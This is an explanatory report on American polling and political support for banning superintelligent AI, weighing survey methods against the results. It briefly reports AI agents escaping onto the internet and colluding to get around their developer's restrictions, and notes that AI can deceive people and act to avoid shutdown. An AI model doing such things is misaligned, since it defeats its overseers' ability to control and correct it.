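# Public and political support for banning superintelligent AI

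## What a superintelligence ban would forbid and how support for it is measured

A superintelligence ban would be a law or treaty against developing AI that clearly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading companies have said they intend to. Pollsters in the United States have asked about various forms of a ban since 2023. In October 2025, scientists and public figures began signing a statement in favor of one, and in September 2026, two members of Congress put forward a bill. Supporters and opponents both cite public opinion, often using answers to questions about quite different policies.

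Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI only as good as a competent professional at law, medicine and programming could fall under the bill but would fall well short of the statement's definition. Poll respondents who say superintelligence should be illegal may have either definition in mind, or may be thinking of robots from films.

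### Why some people want to forbid it

The central fear is loss of control. An AI's behavior emerges from automated training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a finished model and say with confidence what it will pursue in a new situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly drive it extinct. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt. Experts differ widely on how likely such an outcome is, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction should be unacceptable, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for far smaller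 risks.

Other reasons for a ban would apply even if superintelligent machines obeyed people. The signatories of the 2025 statement also worry about people becoming economically obsolete and losing their civil liberties. Scher and colleagues add that an obedient superintelligence might give ten or fewer people control of the most powerful technology in existence. A voter can therefore support a ban because they fear job losses or distrust a few executives, without thinking about extinction.

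A ban might have to last many years, because nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, so their draft treaty allows for decades. They would want researchers to have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, or making an AI's goals match human intentions, before the halt ended.

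Enforcement would get harder in the meantime because, by the estimate they use, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, a result that had taken 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, or one 243rd as many. A limit on computation alone would therefore not be enough, so their treaty would also restrict some research. A cap like this needs support that lasts, not just a large amount of it at the start.

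### Four policies that headlines run together

A permanent ban sets no conditions under which it would end. Under such a ban, a company could keep selling its chatbot and could develop a specialist system for reading X-rays. Unless the ban were repealed, the company could not build a general system better than every human scientist, no matter what researchers learned about safety.

A conditional ban forbids the same project until certain conditions are met. The 2025 statement requires wide agreement among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as strong public support. The X-ray system stays legal throughout, and the artificial super-scientist becomes legal once both conditions are met. The statement does not specify who would decide whether they have been met.

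A pause takes effect at a much lower level of ability and is temporary. The best-known example is a 2023 open letter, quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. A company under such a pause could keep selling its current model but could not train next year's, even if that model would still fall well short of human ability at many tasks.

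Mandatory safety standards let development continue if developers meet certain requirements. For example, a developer might have to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and withhold any model that failed. Any model that passed could be sold, in principle even a superintelligence. These standards are legally binding, unlike the guidelines on deploying AI agents safely that a federal agency would publish under the Stop Rogue AI Act, another proposal in Congress. Companies would be free to ignore those guidelines, as the news site Common Dreams notes.

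| Policy | Keep selling today's model | Train a somewhat stronger one | Build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Legal | Legal | Illegal for good |
| Conditional ban | Legal | Legal | Illegal until the conditions hold |
| Pause | Legal | Illegal until the pause ends | Illegal until the pause ends |
| Mandatory safety standards | Legal if it meets the standards | Legal if it meets the standards | Legal if it meets the standards |

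Real proposals don't fit neatly into the table's categories. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a bill that combines three of the four policies: a permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI, and a new federal regulator, which would have to write safety rules before the pause could end. The draft treaty is meant as a conditional ban, but it would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. The limit is cautious because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. People could still use existing models, but someone who favors banning superintelligence doesn't necessarily support a training limit that models had already passed in 2025.

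### What a poll of 1,000 people can show

Pollsters weight responses so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, race, education and other traits at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pollster interviews 1,000 American adults about a proposal, and half of them have a college degree. Support is 47 percent among graduates and 67 percent among non-graduates, or 57 percent overall. If graduates make up only 35 percent of the adult population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3, which raises support to 60 percent.

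A different sample of 1,000 people would have given a slightly different result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people, so the true figure probably lies between about 57 and 63 percent. Weighting widens the range somewhat. Verasight's *Seven in ten say diplomacy is the best path to world peace*, a real poll of 1,000 people, has a margin of 3.5 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 780 people.

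Estimates for subgroups are less precise because the samples are smaller. If the 1,000 respondents include 300 Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans alone is 5.7 points, and for 100 people under thirty it is almost 10. The margin is even larger for comparisons between subgroups of that size. It is about 8 points for the difference between 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats, so a six-point gap between the parties may be due to chance.

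Polls of all adults include many people who will not vote, and politicians care more about those who will. Pollsters usually identify likely voters by asking people whether they intend to vote and how often they have voted, and people overstate both. If 600 of the 1,000 respondents pass this screen, the margin of error grows to 4 points, and the result depends on how well the screen predicts who will vote.

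A poll's margin of error accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for a recruitment method that skews the sample. Some online panels recruit by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, while others are opt-in, meaning that people sign up through advertisements or reward sites. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test, with nearly 30,000 respondents, that compared three panels of each kind with 28 benchmarks from official sources. The address-recruited panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in panels by 5.8. For adults under thirty, the opt-in error averaged 11 points.

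Much of that error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward and mostly answer yes. About 8 percent of the opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2 percent on the random panels. These answers can inflate measured support. If 80 people in 1,000 say yes to everything and the other 920 split evenly, a survey of an evenly divided public will show 54 percent in favor.

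Fake respondents may now be a problem too. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood examined how AI can rig online surveys, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the threat. One of them works for a company that supplies online respondents.

Opt-in polls can still be useful. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, accepts in a *Q&A* on the subject that they can match random samples when the aim is one figure for all adults, and that poor weighting has made some random-sample polls badly wrong. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further, arguing that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which uses both methods, and Pew has its own stake in random panels.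 It is reasonable to trust an opt-in poll when it shows a large national majority, and to distrust it on young people's views or a narrow lead.

### How wording moves answers

Some respondents agree with whatever the pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it by randomly giving people one of two opposite versions of each of 53 questions. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he did not. Without acquiescence, the two versions would imply the same level of belief, but on most questions they did not, and the original wording sometimes overstated belief by 40 or 50 points.

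Those questions concerned rumors and facts, about which people are often unsure. Opinions on policy may be firmer, but the same remedy applies. For example, 70 percent of one group might agree that an activity should be illegal, while 45 percent of a matching group agree that it should be legal. If nobody is undecided, the second result implies that only 55 percent want it to be illegal. Hill and Roberts would estimate real support at the midpoint, 62.5 percent.

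A support-or-oppose question has a different weakness, which is that people don't have to choose between policies. The same person can support a ban, a pause and safety standards, so three campaigns can each claim a majority. A forced choice shows which policy people prefer. The survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) used both formats. Respondents rated several approaches one at a time, including heavy regulation and an immediate pause, and elsewhere chose between positions ranging from never developing "Superhuman AI" to developing it as fast as possible.

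Forced-choice questions can also mislead, because the pollster picks the options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2002 poll that asked half its sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34 percent chose foreign policy. For the other half, the poll replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52 percent chose that.

Combining two proposals in one question is a simpler fault. People who want only one of them cannot accurately answer a question about "banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a regulator exists." Even the 2025 statement combines a ban with two conditions for ending it, so a yes does not show whether the person cares about the ban or the conditions.

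People also make up some opinions on the spot. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, provides the classic evidence. It analyzed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

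Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest have no real view and answer at random. Political scientists call such random answers nonattitudes. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 13/20, so *s* is 30 percent. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been answering at random, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Converse tested this on a question about government's role in housing and electric power. The predicted correlation was zero for the switchers and 0.47 for everyone else, and the observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

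The fit was that good on only one question, and critics attributed much of the switching to the questions themselves. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, argued that a person's answers can vary around a real attitude. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and took a middle position, that there are many hidden nonattitudes but they shade into weak and half-formed opinions. Random answers alone also can't explain a large majority, because they pull results toward 50 percent. If only 30 percent of people had real opinions and all of them said yes, random answers from the rest would bring the total to 65 percent. A larger majority needs some other source, whether conviction or acquiescence.

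Cues in the question are one such source. George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist. According to HuffPost's *Beware*, 24 percent gave an opinion in one experiment, but only 4 percent did when they had the option of saying they had not thought much about it. When HuffPost and the pollster YouGov repeated the exercise in 2013 and told people that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39 percent of Republicans disagreed with repeal, compared with 3 percent of Democrats.

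Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, calls poll results hypothetical when pollsters first explain an unfamiliar subject to respondents. At best, such results show what the public might think if everyone heard the same briefing. Bryson Gillette's respondents, for example, read a description of Superhuman AI that included the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

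### What deep support would look like

Depth of support depends on how strongly people feel, how important they consider the issue, how much they know about it, how stable their views are and whether they would accept the policy's downsides. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich built a similar early measure, the "Mushiness Index", which has no question about downsides. According to Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, the index is based on whether people feel personally affected by an issue, feel informed about it, discuss it and hold a firm position.

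Pollsters usually measure strength of opinion by asking whether people support a policy strongly or only somewhat. Moore prefers to ask how upset they would be if the opposite happened, and to count those who would not mind as having no opinion. This can greatly change the result. Two ordinary polls on bicycle lanes in New York found overwhelming support and only 6 or 7 percent of people unengaged. Moore's poll, at about the same time, found two camps of similar size and a majority who did not much care.

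Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote or political activity. The best evidence is behavior, such as donations, calls to Congress and changed votes. Failing that, pollsters can ask people to name the issues that matter to them without showing a list. Pew Research Center reports that after the 2008 election, 58 percent of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that decided their vote, but only 35 percent named it when given no list. Converse argued that a controversy has political effects only through its "issue public", the people who have real opinions on it. The smallest of the eight issue publics he examined included less than a fifth of the electorate.

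To measure how informed people's opinions are, pollsters need to test their knowledge as well as ask for their opinions. Smith cites a Gallup survey in which 96 percent of Americans had a view on how important a balanced budget was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced, and 3 percent knew roughly how large the deficit was. Pollsters could do the same for superintelligence by testing whether supporters of a ban know what it would leave legal.

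To show that opinions are stable, researchers must survey the same people again. A flat trend line is not enough, because individual changes can cancel out. In Converse's data, the national totals barely moved even though a great many people changed sides.

Pollsters can test whether support for a policy holds up against its downsides by mentioning them to a random half of the sample. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68 percent of Americans favored military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but 43 percent did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A ban on superintelligence would have downsides too, and Scher and colleagues concede many of them: forgone benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, and losses for industry and financial markets. A fair question would mention both these downsides and the dangers the ban is supposed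 to prevent, since mentioning only the downsides would bias the answers just as surely as omitting them.

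## The view that the public already wants a ban

Advocates of a ban argue that a few companies are taking a deadly risk on everyone's behalf, and that the people who would bear the risk have already said no. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement, relies heavily on polls to argue this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers, want much the same outcome, but mainly because of the danger itself. In Congress, the main proponent of the argument is Sanders, whom Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. When he and Casar announced their bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted him as saying that people in America and throughout the world must decide the future of humanity, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

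### The argument from democratic consent

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a grave risk, including people who own no part of the companies and cannot opt out.
2. Nobody may impose so grave a risk on others without their consent. Since nobody can ask eight billion people one by one, consent has to come through democratic decisions.
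3. The companies are going ahead without that consent.
4. When pollsters ask the public, the public refuses.

Therefore governments should forbid the project, at least until the public agrees to it.

Advocates' evidence for the danger comes mostly from people inside the industry. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers present models low-risk but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Sanders's office also points to an incident in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that companies can lose track of their current systems, but much weaker evidence about how likely a superintelligence would be to cause a catastrophe.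 Someone who thinks that risk is negligible can reject the argument at this first step. The argument doesn't require a high probability, though. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of an AI-enabled bioweapon or an economic collapse would be too much.

The moral claim about consent looks too strong as it stands. Drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines fly over people's houses, and nobody holds a vote on either. Advocates can reply that elected governments write the rules for cars and aircraft, and that neither could kill everyone. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI faces less regulation than "the average food truck". Americans seem to accept the principle of consent. In *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 66 percent agreed that decisions about AI's role in society should require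 democratic support, and 10 percent disagreed.

If a project needs the consent of everyone it endangers, one large group's refusal is enough to show that consent is missing, so American polls can show this without surveys of other countries. By the same reasoning, a future American majority in favor of superintelligence could not authorize it on behalf of Indians or Brazilians.

Whether the companies lack public consent depends on what counts as consent. One argument is that the public has consented through its representatives, since no law forbids trying to build superintelligence and President Trump, whom voters elected, opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Advocates answer that Congress has never voted on the question. They can also cite *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports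 that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. Senator Sanders's office adds that the companies have not kept to terms they set themselves. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if safeguards fell short, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, but the bill's sponsors say that none has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments.

The claim that the public refuses superintelligence can mean either that people have not agreed to it or that they want the law to forbid it. The consent argument depends only on the first, weaker claim, which is easy to support. When Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025, only 16 percent wanted companies to develop "Superhuman AI" through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The claim that the public already wants a ban is stronger, and the evidence for it depends on what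 pollsters asked.

Even if every step holds, the argument supports only a conditional ban, because a public that rejects superintelligence today may accept it in ten years. The 2025 statement is consistent with this, since it would keep the prohibition until there was strong public support for lifting it. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill needs a further reason, such as a belief that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence.

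### Polls from 2023

Pollsters first asked about a pause, after an open letter in March 2023 called for one of at least six months. Across three versions of YouGov's question, 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 19 to 23 percent opposed it. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which might have led respondents to defer to the experts.

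Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tested a less leading question in April 2023. The organization told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and it briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. Support was 51 percent and opposition 25 percent, with 20 percent neutral and 4 percent unsure. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults on Prolific, an opt-in panel, and adjusted the results to match the national population.

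Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The opposing view is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because YouGov also included a short statement of opposition in one of its three versions and still found 60 percent in favor and 21 percent against. The difference between the two panels could explain some of the gap. Even in the less favorable poll, about twice as many respondents supported a pause as opposed it.

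Other answers in the same survey suggest that few people felt strongly. About 72 percent said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Forty-eight percent expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31 percent expected more harm than good. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent who picked nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" and predicted that positions more extreme than a pause would have little mass appeal.

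Later that year, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter rules on AI, asked voters whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 percent agreed, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent did not know. The proposal went further than a six-month pause because it had no end date. But respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with a single statement, a format that encourages people to agree.

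Sigal Samuel, a writer at Vox, attributed the public's reluctance to what it had learned from social media. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"*, Samuel argued that Americans had come to distrust technology executives and no longer assumed that new technology was good. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports a result that fits this account, from an August 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

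The same August poll found that 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, 72 percent still wanted to slow it, but 15 percent wanted to speed it up. The extra detail apparently led some undecided people to side with the industry without changing the views of those who wanted AI slowed.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, got a much less lopsided answer in its recurring AIMS survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 percent thought AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were uncertain. The 49 percent figure is 23 points below the AI Policy Institute's figure for the same year. The AIMS question gives people who are content with the present pace an obvious answer, which a question about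 slowing down or speeding up may not.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The most quoted figure in the debate is 64 percent, from a survey Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read that Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They later chose the position closest to their own on how such AI should be developed.

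Bryson Gillette's figure of 64 percent "not bought in" combines two answers. Thirty percent of adults said that nobody should ever develop Superhuman AI, and about 34 percent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. For "Expert-level AI", meaning systems about as good as skilled professionals, 17 percent said never and 40 percent said only once it was safe.

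The sponsor's summary is one source of the confusion about this number. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) correctly gives 64 percent as the total for both answers in one place. Elsewhere, it applies the figure to people who would wait for scientific agreement on safety, and mentions those who would never allow development as if they were additional. On a different question, the survey also found that 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

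In late 2025, 30 percent of Americans favored something like a permanent ban. The 34 percent who would wait for proof of safety are harder to classify. Some may want a law that forbids superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Others may want something like drug approval, in which companies develop a product and regulators decide whether they can sell it. About three-quarters of the sample supported regulation of that kind in another question. Anyone who claims that 64 percent of Americans want superintelligence banned is counting all of the 34 percent as supporters of a conditional ban.

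Advocates also point out that better-informed people were more cautious. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 72 percent of high scorers were not bought in, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. That gap is much too large to be chance. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already saw AI as dangerous had an advantage. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way, with 46 percent supporting unrestricted development.

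The survey question closest to the 2025 statement was in *AI Principles*, conducted on February 19 and 20, 2026. Its sponsor appears to be the Future of Life Institute, whose initials are in the file name of the results. Respondents said whether they agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Sixty-nine percent agreed (45 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat), 9 percent disagreed, and 24 percent were not sure.

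The surrounding questions probably increased agreement with the claim. It appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", right after two statements about human control that more than 80 percent of respondents endorsed. Anyone who had just agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI would find it awkward to reject the next item. Even so, respondents did not answer every item the same way. Between 67 and 69 percent strongly agreed with the neighboring statements on human control and shutdown switches, and only about 14 percent were unsure about them, so the prohibition clearly had weaker support. The sample was also less informative than its size suggests, since the stated margin of error of 4.7 points is about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give.

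In the same survey, 76 percent of respondents agreed and 6 percent disagreed with another, unconditional statement that nobody should design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, that would be a permanent ban on fully automated recursive self-improvement, which many researchers see as the most likely route to superintelligence. But the statement covers four abilities, and a respondent could easily agree because of the weapons alone.

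In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. The firm published the result the day after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, so the interviews almost certainly took place before most of the publicity about his resignation. Respondents judged the pause and the permanent ban as one package, so the result doesn't show how many supported each part.

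Later that month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent were opposed, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. Opposing what companies are doing doesn't necessarily mean wanting to make it illegal. Some of the 58 percent might prefer a government project, or might dislike the idea without wanting Congress involved.

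| Date | Pollster | Sample | What respondents judged | For restriction | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov | US adults | Pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | The same kind of pause, in more neutral wording | 51% | 25% |
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Voters | Regulation to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% |
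| Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed safe | 64% (30% never) | 16% |
| Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | – |
| Feb. 2026 | *AI Principles* | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibition until scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 9% |
| Sept. 2026 | Data for Progress | 1,300+ likely voters | Permanent ban on superintelligence plus a temporary pause | 68% | 25% |
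| Sept. 2026 | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | – |

### How much the results can bear

A majority favored restriction in all these polls, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one wherever both figures are available. Sampling problems are unlikely to explain margins this large. Opt-in panels can be off by several points, but an error of that size would not make a 69 to 9 result close.

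Yes-saying is a more serious worry, because agreeing usually meant supporting a restriction. The September 2026 question about companies building superintelligence is a partial check on this. If Bryson Gillette asked whether people supported or opposed it, as the result implies, people who say yes to everything would have been counted in favor of building. The share favoring restriction was lower than in the other polls from 2025 and 2026, as we would expect if yes-saying had raised support in those polls, but it was still a majority. The two kinds of question are too different to average as Hill and Roberts would, so the size of the effect is unknown.

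Opposition ranged from 9 to 25 percent, and much of that variation probably comes from how easily respondents could avoid taking a side. In the February 2026 survey, "Not Sure" was the middle option on the scale, and almost a quarter of respondents chose it. In the Data for Progress survey, only 7 percent took no side. Among people who did take a side, 88 percent favored the prohibition in February and 73 percent favored the Sanders-Casar package in September. The February proposal was easier to accept because it was conditional and involved no pause on current development, so the difference does not show that support fell.

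The polls in the table cannot show whether support has grown since 2023, because no pollster asked the same question in two different years. The difference between the AI Policy Institute's 63 percent and the 69 percent of February 2026 may reflect rising support, or a proposal with more appealing conditions. Bryson Gillette polled all adults in 2025 and registered voters in 2026, and also changed the question.

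Most of the sponsors already wanted restrictions when they commissioned their polls. They may not have distorted anything, but they chose the questions and could decide which results to publicize. The clearest exception is YouGov's early polls, which were only about a temporary pause on some kinds of development. Respondents also had little reason to say no. None of the questions in the table, as reported, mentioned a downside of a ban, such as delayed medical research, and only the 2025 question that produced the 64 percent offered another policy that might address the same fears.

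### The reply from independent polls

Advocates reply that pollsters with no stake in a ban find the same unease. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in an April 2026 memo that the public's wish for "regulation or prohibition" is consistent across dozens of polls. It cites a 2024 YouGov poll in which AI was the industry, out of 40, that Americans were most eager to regulate, and a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to developing AI. Of the more than twenty polls the memo lists, only the Future of Life Institute's survey included a question about stopping advanced AI or never building it. The others cover matters such as the pace of development, child safety and deepfakes.

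There is strong independent evidence that the public thinks AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported almost the same result from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, with 64 percent saying too fast and 8 percent too slow. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a September poll that found a lower figure, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast.

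People also say they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's partner and sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that works to keep America ahead in technology, so it had no obvious interest in this answer.

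Many people also fear the outcome that advocates talk about most. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This matters for the consent argument, because people who don't trust a company's leaders have probably not agreed to let them take risks on their behalf. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. A ban on superintelligence would do little to stop people from misusing existing systems.

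Independent pollsters have also repeated some of their questions, which gives a better idea of trends. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good. The figure was 53 percent in September 2026, little changed from March 2026. But in spring 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in March 2025 it found only 37 percent, on what appears to be much the same question. General pessimism about AI has grown since 2025, but fear of extinction has not risen steadily since ChatGPT became popular.

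These polls support the advocates' weaker claim, that Americans have not agreed to the race toward superintelligence. They offer much less support for the claim that Americans want superintelligence banned, but advocates sometimes treat the two claims as the same. In a post quoted in BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, Sanders wrote that it was time Congress "listened to the American people". He cited figures showing that 70 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 97 percent thought AI safety should be regulated. Someone could easily hold both views and still oppose a ban.

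Support for stopping is much lower when respondents can choose a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found in June 2026 that likely voters preferred safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21 percent, although the institute's 2023 question had produced one of the first majorities for preventing superintelligence.

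## The view that the public wants safety rules and not a ban

Others conclude that the public wants AI made safe rather than stopped. The AI Policy Institute argues that most voters prefer binding rules to either a ban or no regulation. On this view, Americans fear uncontrolled AI but don't object to AI continuing to improve. Good rules would address that fear and keep the benefits, so people support a ban mostly when they aren't offered such rules.

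Pollsters without an obvious stake have found large majorities for rules. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent would not. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent want independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

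Support for standards in the Quinnipiac and Verasight polls is well above the 58 to 69 percent who favored restriction in the 2025 and 2026 polls on superintelligence. But these questions did not make respondents choose between policies, and someone who wants superintelligence outlawed has good reason to support safety tests too.

### The June 2026 survey

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels to choose between standards and a ban. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points.

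Respondents compared three policies, two at a time (the full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", AI producers would face no new requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop the models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Under the "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build any system more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved that such systems would be safe.

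The AI Policy Institute had put the same three choices to 2,830 likely voters in January, and its *Generic Toplines* (2026) show almost identical results.

| Choice | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 81% to 8% | 78% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 64% to 22% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 62% to 20% | 63% to 17% |

The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the January poll focused on House districts, and the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presents its results as the views of battleground voters. It is still reassuring that the three policies ranked in the same order in both polls, even though 65 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in January, compared with 56 percent in June.

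Safety standards beat both a ban and no regulation head to head, which is good evidence that they are the public's first choice among the three. A ban comes second, with 63 percent preferring it to no regulation. The AI Policy Institute interprets that result more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban.

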